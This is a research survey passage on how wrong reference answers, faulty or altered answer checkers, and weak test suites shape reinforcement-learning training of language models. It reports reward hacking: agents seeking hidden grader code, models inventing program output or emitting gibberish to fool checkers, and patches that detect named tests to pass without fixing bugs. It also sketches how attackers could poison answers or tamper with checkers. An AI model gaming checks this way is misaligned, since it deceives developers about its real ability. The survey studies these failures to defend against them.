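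OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion, agents increasingly tried to find hidden files or evaluation code, and the training reinforced this habit without any outsider having planted it. If a developer finds that a grader has been read or altered, the cause could therefore be the model in training as well as an outside attacker.

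## What do corrupted reference answers do to a model?

The most direct way to poison a shared problem set is to change the answers stored in it. The damage depends largely on whether the policy ever gives a changed answer.

### One changed answer

In the rectangle problem, six of the policy's eight responses gave the correct area, 12, and two gave 14. If someone changes the stored reference to 14, the checker accepts the two wrong responses and rejects the six right ones. The mean reward falls from 0.75 to 0.25 while the standard deviation stays at 0.433, so each 14 gets an advantage of +1.73 and each 12 gets −0.58. These advantages are the same size as before but have the opposite sign, so training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer as strongly as it previously pushed it away.

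If the new reference is 20, none of the eight responses matches it. Every reward and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the reward on that problem.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of wrong reference active and inactive noisy labels. An active label is a wrong answer that the policy has some chance of giving, and an inactive one is a wrong answer that it has no chance of giving. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the answer turns up in the sampled responses, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, and so hardly any label is strictly inactive. A mistake that the policy makes 5% of the time will appear in about a third of groups of eight responses. If only one response in the group makes it, that response gets the same +2.65 as any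 lone success, so training can strongly reinforce even a fairly rare mistake.

Inactive labels still weaken training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, on 800 problems from DAPO's maths set, after replacing some references with text the model was unlikely to write. The model averaged 24.8% on six maths tests before training. After training, it averaged 44.5% with a tenth of the references replaced, 38.7% with three-tenths and 36.1% with half.

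Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to wasted responses, but that may not fully explain it. Replacing half the references still leaves 400 good problems, and Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that slightly older Qwen models learned about as much from eight maths problems as from 2,048.

Correctly labelled problems can also hide the damage from wrong references for a while. In a run with half the references wrong, Yang and colleagues tracked how often the model's most common answer to each problem was actually correct. Early in training, this accuracy rose about as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the others, but later it fell behind on the mislabelled ones. All the problems train the same parameters, so what the model learns from the correctly labelled problems initially helps it with the mislabelled ones too.

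### When do errors slow learning, and when do they reverse it?

A short calculation covers both kinds of wrong reference, along with other errors in the reward. Let *a* be the false-positive rate among wrong responses and *b* the false-negative rate among correct ones. Let *c* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = a + (1 - a - b)\,c$$

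Setting *c* to 0 gives *a*, and setting it to 1 gives 1 − *b*, as it should. Every response receives the first term, *a*, so GRPO removes it when subtracting the group's mean. This leaves the real difference between right and wrong responses, multiplied by *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index. *J* is 1 when the rewards are perfect and 0 when right and wrong responses earn the reward equally often.

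The rectangle problem gives all three signs of *J*.

| Stored reference | *a* | *b* | *J* | Advantage of each 12 | Advantage of each 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a problem has one correct answer and the stored reference is wrong, a sound checker rejects every correct response. *b* is then 1 and *J* is −*a*, where *a* is the share of the policy's wrong responses that match the false reference. *J* is therefore negative for that problem if the policy sometimes gives the false reference as its answer. For example, if the false reference is 14 and a quarter of the policy's wrong responses give 14, *J* is −0.25. Training tends to strengthen this effect, because it makes 14 more common among the wrong responses, which raises *a*.

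Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used *J* to predict the course of training. If *p* is the probability that the policy answers a problem wrongly, their simplest equation for GRPO is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the reward. One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) is there because GRPO needs both right and wrong responses to compare. The other is there because a probability close to 0 or 1 moves very little when the model's underlying scores change.

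Everything on the right side of the equation apart from *J* and the minus sign is positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of *J*. Wrong answers die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below zero. If *J* is zero, there is no systematic change. As long as *J* stays positive, errors in the reward affect how fast the policy learns but not its final behavior. Late in training, with the false-negative rate held fixed, halving *J* doubles the time the policy needs to reach a given low rate of mistakes.

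Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. *J* stays positive for many weak test suites, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that wrong solutions did not become more common in training with real weak suites.

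Real training runs are finite, though, so a slower run may never catch up. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Python model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

The equation also treats each problem separately, whereas a real dataset mixes good and bad references. If a tenth of the references are plausible mistakes, *J* averaged over the dataset is at least 0.8, which suggests slightly slower learning overall. But on the problems with altered references, the wrong answer still gets a higher reward than the right one.

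### Answers that are really wrong

To measure how much wrong reference answers harm a model, researchers need a set of wrong answers, which has proved hard to make. In 2025, Shao and colleagues collected incorrect answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, gave to DeepScaleR problems. They reported that training on these answers brought the model within 5 points of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers, chosen at random, and found that 8 were correct.

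Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list, and GPT-5 checked for matches that Math-Verify had missed. The researchers inspected samples by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions until they found no mistakes in a fresh sample of 100. They removed 16.4% of the set because the supposedly wrong answers were judged correct, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

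They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO. It scored lower than a model trained on correct references, by 9.0 points on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH collection), 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. Across runs with different shares of wrong references, the gap grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong. Some of the AIME and AMC problems came out after the model did, so it can't have memorised those.

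Even the model trained entirely on wrong reference answers beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but it did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. A response can match a reference only if the checker can find its final answer, so training on wrong references still teaches the model to put its answer where the checker can find it.

When given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one. Zhu and Kang call the process behind this a confirmation-bias loop. The wrong references came from the same model, so it could produce them easily, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct references. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the corrupted run was going better. The model's responses also became less varied and were 5.2% to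 23.9% shorter than those of models trained on clean data.

Random references did more harm. Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started, even though they stopped the run early. According to the equation, the policy should hardly move, because a random number rarely matches a response and *J* should therefore be close to zero. One possible reason for the drop is that a lone match in their groups of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, which would give a few lucky guesses a large influence.

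All these errors came from a model or a random-number generator. To study human errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a public set of questions about databases, each stored with a reference SQL query. A model earns the reward if its query returns the same result as the reference query. They sampled 600 items and corrected 372 of them, with one author proposing each correction and another checking it. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original items than after training on the corrected ones. The test set's answers were also corrected, so a model couldn't score well by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

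BIRD is the best evidence here on accidental errors in reference answers, because nobody introduced its errors for an experiment. It also shows that the damage isn't limited to one maths model. But the training set was small and the models went through it ten times, so the amount of damage may differ with larger sets.

### Why other experiments found tolerance

Several experiments have suggested that RLVR barely needs correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 DeepScaleR problems. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6% with the original reference answers, to 71.8% when 60% of them were wrong, and to 67.8% when 90% were wrong.

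Most of that rise had little to do with correct reference answers. Before training, the model boxed its final answer on only 60% of the MATH-500 problems, and about 40% of its responses ended in repeated text. Rewarding it just for giving a readable answer raised its accuracy to 65.0%. Correct references therefore added about 8.6 points more. That gain fell to 6.8 points when 60% of the references were wrong and to 2.8 when 90% were wrong.

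The type of wrong answer also matters. Wang and colleagues made most of their wrong answers by adding or subtracting a number up to 10 and sometimes changing the sign. Many of these were probably answers the model would rarely give, which makes them inactive or nearly so.

The same researchers also trained the model on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail, trying four different reference answers. The exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70.

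| Stored reference | What kind of answer it is | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 | The dataset's own answer, slightly off | 74.8% |
| 12.7 | Correct to one decimal place | 73.4% |
| 929725 | Wrong, and the model never guesses it | 64.4% |
| 4 | Wrong, but the model sometimes gives it | 57.0% |

The wrong answer the model could give did more harm than the absurd one, as one would expect from the distinction between active and inactive labels. The comparison covers only one problem and one model, but it is unusually clean.

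The dataset's reference answer was 12.8, but the correct answer is 12.7. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8. Within 100 steps, it was giving the rewarded answer, 12.8, almost every time. Yet its general ability improved as much as it did when trained on the correct answer. The reward reinforces the whole response, and almost all of the working that leads to 12.8 is sound. An attacker who wanted to damage the model would need a false answer that usually comes from bad reasoning.

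The model improved with 929725 even though every advantage was zero. The training setup included an entropy term, which encourages varied output regardless of the reward. Wang and colleagues found that this term alone could raise the score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps, after which the output turned random and the score dropped to zero. Training on an inactive problem therefore isn't always equivalent to leaving it out. Wang and colleagues reported the best score from each run, whereas Zhu and Kang saw their random-answer run deteriorate by the end of its second pass through the data. Timing might partly explain why the two results differ.

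Lv and colleagues (2025) corrupted the rewards instead of the references, flipping them on 40% of questions so that wrong responses earned 1 and right ones earned 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Flipping 40% of rewards makes *a* and *b* both 0.4, so *J* is 0.2 and learning should continue. With half the rewards flipped, *J* is zero, and the model learned nothing.

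Zhu and Kang object that random flips poorly imitate the errors that occur in practice. A flip rewards every wrong response to a question alike, and seeing the same question again without a flip undoes some of the damage. A wrong reference answer instead rewards the same mistake every time the question appears. Gupta and Joshi accept this distinction and think it resolves most of the apparent contradiction between the studies.

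The results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of rewards flipped, while Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with half the references wrong. The comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differ. Lv and colleagues focused mainly on how much their model had improved, and Zhu and Kang on how far theirs fell short of one trained on clean data.

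This doesn't explain all of the conflict. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, even though *J* was 0.4 and the model should only have learned more slowly.

### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve even when its rewards have nothing to do with its responses. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues assigned rewards at random. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 this way, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Random rewards make *J* zero, so in theory the model shouldn't have improved at all. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than the model.

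One explanation involves clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. A token with a probability of 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Random updates could therefore favour tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. Shao and colleagues thought this strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code.

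Wu and colleagues think training on corrupted reference answers strengthened Qwen's memory of the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text alone. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

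Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and trained on those. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted ones quickly ruined the model's performance. The comparison is imperfect because exact answers to these problems were so rare that the correct reward gave partial credit for close ones, whereas the random reward was always 0 or 1. Even so, it is strong evidence against the idea that random rewards teach mathematics.

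*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But the paper treated questions as leaked if the model went from getting them wrong to getting them right during training, so it can't independently show that leakage explains the gains.

It is not settled whether clipping and memory explain the gains. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the bias from clipping was too small to explain them, and that models outside the Qwen family also improved. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that clipping might affect training stability without being necessary for every gain. It also describes how Qwen2.5-Math improved under random rewards when it trained on maths problems, but barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC when the prompts came from WildChat, a collection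 of ordinary chatbot conversations.

Nobody has completely separated these explanations, and the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping settings. A rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the answers used in training were correct.

### The model's own commonest mistake

An attacker who wanted to make a model less accurate would do well to choose wrong reference answers that the model already gives. Rahman and colleagues tested almost exactly this, in a study of unreliable data rather than attacks. They took 2,048 problems for each combination of model and subject. For each problem they wanted to corrupt, they sampled 96 responses and replaced the reference answer with the most common wrong answer.

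They had already discarded problems that the model solved in all or none of 16 attempts. The model solved each remaining problem in some attempts but not others, so almost every false reference would have been active.

Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of references corrupted as they did with clean data. Qwen models learning maths or science still improved on their starting scores with up to 70% corrupted. Llama models got worse once about 50% of references were corrupted, as did Qwen on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links), which are rare in the text that models learn from. Llama also learned the false answers unusually quickly. On maths, its reward rose at almost the same rate however many references were wrong.

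These results are more consistent with Zhu and Kang's than they may appear. A model that loses 1.5 points when 10% of references are wrong can still be close to a clean run, and a model can keep improving on its starting score while falling well short of what it would have reached with correct references.

The noise model offers a partial explanation for Qwen's tolerance. If a share *g* of the references is wrong, *J* averaged over the problems is 1 − *g*(1 + *a*). With 70% wrong, the average stays above zero as long as the most common mistake makes up less than about 43% of the model's wrong answers. That seems plausible on hard problems, where wrong answers tend to vary. The average is only a rough guide, since some problems influence the model more than others.

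Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's worse results to differences in what the models learned before RLVR. Llama often reached correct answers through working that did not support them, which suggests memorisation. To test the idea, they trained a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then trained it to imitate detailed worked solutions. The model then improved under RLVR even with 70% of the references corrupted, whereas Meta's standard version did not. A model's earlier training therefore matters more than the family it belongs to.

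An attacker would need only a public model such as Qwen and some sampled responses to copy their method, but would have to guess which model people will train. Qwen's most common mistake might be one that another model rarely makes, in which case the label would be inactive and the damage much smaller. Rahman and colleagues chose the false answers separately for each model, so their results don't show how well one poisoned file would work on several models.

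The number of answers an attacker would have to alter is a bigger obstacle. The smallest share of corrupted answers that Zhu and Kang report is 10%, which lowered their model's score by 1.5 points. In DAPO, that would mean altering the answers to about 1,700 of its 17,000 problems. A few hundred altered answers would be about 2% of the set, and a loss smaller than 1.5 points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. Scattered wrong answers are therefore a weak way to sabotage a model's general ability. An attacker might instead alter every reference answer on one narrow topic in the same way, so that the model learned a consistent false rule, but this was not tested in any of these experiments.

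## What does a faulty or altered answer checker teach?

One faulty rule in an answer checker can penalise the same correct notation, or reward the same kind of mistake, on thousands of problems.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

Xin measured how often checkers wrongly reject answers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is a mistake, so nobody has to judge the rejections by hand. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts on the rewrites and some deliberately wrong answers.

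| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from the DeepSeek-Math family | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Reference checker (text, then numbers, then SymPy) | 87.3% | It couldn't read the answer and gave no verdict |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

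The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers, so switching a project from one to the other would change about half of these verdicts without any change to the library's code. The table doesn't rank the checkers by quality, because Xin scored each one only on the forms of answer it is supposed to handle. Models don't write all these variants equally often, so a policy trained with the last checker wouldn't necessarily lose 46% of its rewards.

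Xu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model answer problems from Big-Math and collected 226,000 responses that the Prime checker rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual review of 200 found one error in their judgements. The checker most often rejected correct responses because the response or the reference answer contained ordinary words.

That figure is a share of rejections, so it doesn't show what share of all correct answers a checker rejects. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this for three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, and found that they rejected 14% of correct responses on average. More than 99% of the responses they accepted were correct. The checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. The same checker may therefore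 do more harm to stronger models.

Rejecting correct answers wastes training. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the Prime checker found no correct response to about half of the problems, while the language-model judges found none for 35%. For the other 15% or so, the policy had produced a correct answer but every reward was zero, so it learned nothing from that answer.

Adding TinyV, a small checker model, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5%. Almost all of the gain came from one test, which TinyV's developers had built from answers that are hard to check. On the other three, the average rose by only 0.2 points, though the developers scored those tests with the Prime checker, which may have hidden some improvement. Huang, Zeng and colleagues also tried a language model as a second checker, after Math-Verify. The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.3%,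 with improvements on all six tests.

### Why one checker accepts 10,001 for 10,000

Rule-based checkers accept wrong answers much less often, but Xin found that the reference checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000. The other three checkers rejected all off-by-one answers.

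The cause is a relative tolerance of 0.0001. The checker accepts an answer *x* for a reference *g* if

$$\frac{|x-g|}{|g|} \leq 0.0001$$

The checker therefore allows an error of up to 0.0001 times the reference answer. For the rectangle with an area of 12, the limit is 0.0012, so 13 fails. For a reference answer of 9,999, the limit is 0.9999, so an answer off by one still fails. For 10,000, the limit is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. For 250,000, the limit is 25, so the checker accepts anything from 249,975 to 250,025.

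A relative tolerance is sensible for rounded decimals, but not for problems that ask for an exact count. The checker accepted 16.0% of all the off-by-one answers in the audit, but this average doesn't show that it starts accepting them when the correct answer reaches 10,000. Answers in the AIME competition never exceed 999, so a team that tested the checker only on AIME problems would never see the fault. An attacker could lower the threshold to 100 by changing one or two characters to raise the tolerance to 0.01.

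Xin didn't train any models, so the audit can't show what a policy would learn from such a rule.

### Training on an altered checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faulty rules to a correct checker and trained models on the results. This is the closest experiment to actual tampering with a checker. They were studying naturally occurring errors rather than attacks, but an attacker could add the same rules.

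The experiments used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always compute correctly. At every step, the model being trained wrote four responses to each of 64 new problems. The altered checker set the rewards, while the original checker was used to count the correct responses. Most runs lasted 500 steps. Both models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B, began with about 20% of their responses correct.

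| Change to the checker | Qwen's final accuracy | OLMo's final accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
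| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up near its normal accuracy, or would if training continued. For example, both models first learned to avoid the formula marker, then improved at arithmetic almost as usual. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Both then improved at arithmetic.

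A plateau occurs when the policy earns the full reward before it has mastered the task. With the 10% tolerance, the checker accepted nearly every wrong response by about step 50. All four responses in a group then usually earned a reward of 1, and learning stalled. The "Certainly" rule had a similar effect. The models learned to open with the word and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but the reward gave them little incentive to improve further.

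The "python" rule destroyed the ability that training was supposed to improve. The models replaced their usual working with a short program and made up its output, because they couldn't run the code. One response gave about −33.05 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637, and the checker rewarded it because it contained "python".

Extra attempts barely helped the trained model. Qwen found the correct answer within 16 attempts on 86.2% of problems before training, but on only 4.0% after training with the "python" rule. The researchers saw the same pattern across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All runs used decimal sums, so the exact drop may not carry over to harder mathematics.

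The tolerance results are also relevant to Xin's audit because Xin's reference checker uses a tolerance of 0.0001. When Egashira and colleagues started from a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, it plateaued at that tolerance and collapsed at larger ones. The model could already get very close to many correct answers, so getting them exactly right earned little extra reward.

### When can a policy exploit an error?

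Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. A faulty rule has no effect if the policy never writes the trigger. The instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so when the checker had a faulty rule triggered by "python", the model learned almost as if the checker were sound.

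The pattern also has to raise the expected reward. Suppose that a share *s* of the responses containing the pattern are really correct, and that the checker accepts the wrong ones with probability *f*. If responses without the pattern earn an average reward of *h*, the pattern pays when

$$s + f(1-s) > h$$

Responses with invented program output are almost never correct, so *s* is close to zero and the condition becomes roughly *f* > *h*. The original "python" rule always fired, so *f* was 1. Writing fake code therefore brought more reward on average than doing the sum, as long as the policy made any mistakes.

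Egashira and colleagues also tried a rule that accepted responses containing "python" only half the time. The models didn't exploit it and trained almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the word's conditional advantage being too low. Conditional advantage is the average advantage that responses containing a pattern would get from a correct checker, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty rule accepts them. The inequality explains the result better. When *f* is 0.5, fake code gets more reward than ordinary answers only while the policy's ordinary accuracy is below about 50%. The models started at around 20%, so fake code did get more reward at first, but they probably became good enough at arithmetic before fake code could become common.

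The outcome was less clear-cut when the faulty rule fired 80% of the time. Training slowed a lot, and Qwen seemed to be collapsing until about step 100, when it began to recover. An attacker might make a faulty rule intermittent so that fewer people notice it, but in this experiment that also made the rule much less harmful.

Once the policy exploits a rule, the effects depend on what else comes with the pattern the rule accepts. Egashira and colleagues studied this by training OLMo 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. The table shows four of those runs.

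| Phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrases with positive conditional advantage tended to appear in good working, so rewarding them caused a plateau. "Reason step by" came from the instructions, and rewarding it taught the model to repeat those instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, but it was rarer and faded during training.

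The checker accepted every response containing "let me verify", so the phrase satisfied the inequality, but it didn't spread. Satisfying the inequality is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a pattern to spread. The policy has fewer chances to learn a rare pattern before ordinary accuracy rises, and once most responses are correct, using the pattern adds little reward.

To cause a collapse, an attacker would have to find a pattern that the policy already produces fairly often and that usually comes with bad answers. As with wrong reference answers, the best pattern would depend on the model being trained.

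Once wrong responses that the checker accepts become common, they can keep spreading. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derived one reason, which is that wrong responses contribute more to the next update as their share of accepted responses grows. They also proved that if a checker accepts every correct response, its training record looks the same whether the other accepted responses are right or wrong. A developer who logs only the responses and this checker's verdicts therefore cannot tell whether the model is improving or exploiting the checker.

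### How much access to a correct checker does training need?

Egashira and colleagues tested a partial remedy by switching back to the original checker at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays but didn't stop the collapse caused by "python". They prevented that collapse only by using the original checker on every second step.

In most cases the policy kept using the rewarded trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. The altered checker then rewarded every response, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the correct checker. A model trained this way can score well and still have the habit it learned from the faulty rule.

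### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. The table of altered checkers supports this. Qwen lost 3.4 points when the checker accepted half of all wrong responses at random, but 85 points when it accepted only the wrong responses that contained "python", even though the initial error rate was very low. Because that rate was so low, measuring *J* before training would not have revealed the problem.

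Egashira and colleagues tested this even more directly by making the checker's 10% tolerance one-sided, so that it accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. This rule wrongly accepted fewer responses at the start than the two-sided rule but produced a worse model, especially with OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided rule steadily pushes the model towards answers that are too high or too low.

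*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a much smaller model, a network of about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers held the error rate fixed and varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, an average of 12.8% of the responses the checker accepted were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each of the 64 problems, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model's accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share rose to 16.0% and accuracy reached only 84.0%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rejecting a wrong answer on 63 problems also discourages the model from giving it on the one problem where it is accepted. A wrong answer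 accepted on every problem is never discouraged in this way. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model.

Their comparison of repairs is more relevant to tampering. One repair removed a wrong answer that all the problems shared, and another removed the same number of scattered errors. The first repair left the model 8 points more accurate than the second did, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The average reward stayed above 97% with either repair, so a developer watching the reward would have seen little difference.

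This suggests that one faulty rule in a checker could do more harm than unrelated wrong reference answers affecting the same number of problems. But the model was tiny, and the researchers had taught it the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began. The results were also unstable. In the ten runs where all the problems shared a wrong answer, between 2% and 56% of accepted responses were wrong by the end.

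Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a similar pattern outside mathematics. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked an action, and could calculate exactly which reasons mattered. One checker rewarded sufficient reasons but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. By the end, the model scored 0.940 out of 1 on the faulty checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact checker, the true score rose to 0.871.

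Another checker in the same study rewarded the model only for naming the right decision. Before training, this checker was no better than chance at telling a good explanation from a bad one, while the checker that encouraged padding got about a fifth of such comparisons wrong. Yet the decision-only checker did less damage, leaving the true score at 0.714, because almost every response earned the full reward and 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing.

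The error rate still matters. Rejecting half of OLMo's correct responses at random lowered its score by 13.5 points, far more than the systematic rule against a formula marker did. Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments in which random errors lowered scores by up to 30.7 points. The "python" rule was catastrophic when it fired 100% of the time but nearly harmless at 50%. Whether the policy can exploit an error depends on the error's structure, but the rate can determine whether exploiting it is worthwhile.

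Exploitable patterns also occur in more realistic checkers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied plausible bugs in checkers for mathematics, software commands and code. Automated searches and simple learning programs found responses that earned high rewards but were mostly wrong. The paper shows that such responses exist, but the learning programs were simpler than language models, and a language model in ordinary training might not find them.

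### Using a language model as the second checker

When a language model reviews the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, the policy can be rewarded for a wrong answer just by getting the model to accept it.

To improve their second checker, Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small DeepSeek model to judge answers, and its accuracy on a fixed test set rose. But when they used it behind Math-Verify in training, the reward suddenly jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's independent judgements of the same policy got worse. The policy had learned to output a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish, which the second checker accepted. Training eventually collapsed. The DeepSeek model without the extra fine-tuning had caused no such problem.

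The researchers then tested 13 kinds of deceptive answer on a range of checker models. Models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were often easy to fool, and one accepted 77.9% of wrong answers that came with an explanation. The xVerify models, which give a verdict directly, accepted very few. In a full training run with an xVerify model, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement throughout. The type of checker model may therefore matter more than its accuracy on ordinary answers, though the training comparison included only a few models.

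The unmodified DeepSeek model also had obvious weaknesses in these tests, even though the policy hadn't exploited them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues think the policy may not have been strong enough to find them. A checker model that was safe for one policy could therefore fail with a more capable one. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues didn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, so its accuracy gains don't show how risky it is.

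Similar exploits have appeared without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language-model judge in which 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the judging model wrongly accepted them. An extra check on the style of the agent's output stopped the exploit.

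An attacker who altered a checker model's parameters might be able to make it accept a chosen phrase, much like the "python" rule. None of these experiments tested such an attack.

### Proof checkers

Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid many of these problems because they verify every step of a proof instead of comparing final answers. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If the Lean version of a problem contains contradictory assumptions, a policy can prove any conclusion from them and earn the reward without solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. An attacker could therefore alter the statements without touching the proof checker. To catch the change, someone would have to compare each formal statement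 with the original problem, which Lean can't do.

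## What do weak or altered test suites teach?

Language models fairly often write programs that pass every test but are wrong, and some of these programs have ended up in the data used to train coding agents.

### A patch written for the test

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 bug reports from Python projects, each with tests and a gold patch. One of its tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django mishandled binary data, such as an image, when a PostgreSQL database supplied it in a container called a memoryview. The gold patch converts the container's contents into bytes. The test puts the word "memoryview" into such a container and checks that Django returns the same word.

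Rajan asked a language model for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. For this task, it wrote a patch that returns the word "memoryview" whatever the container holds. It passes the test, but a website using it would send visitors that word instead of an image. Another patch set up a secure database connection only if the file names matched those in the test. A third checked which functions were running and behaved differently inside two named tests.

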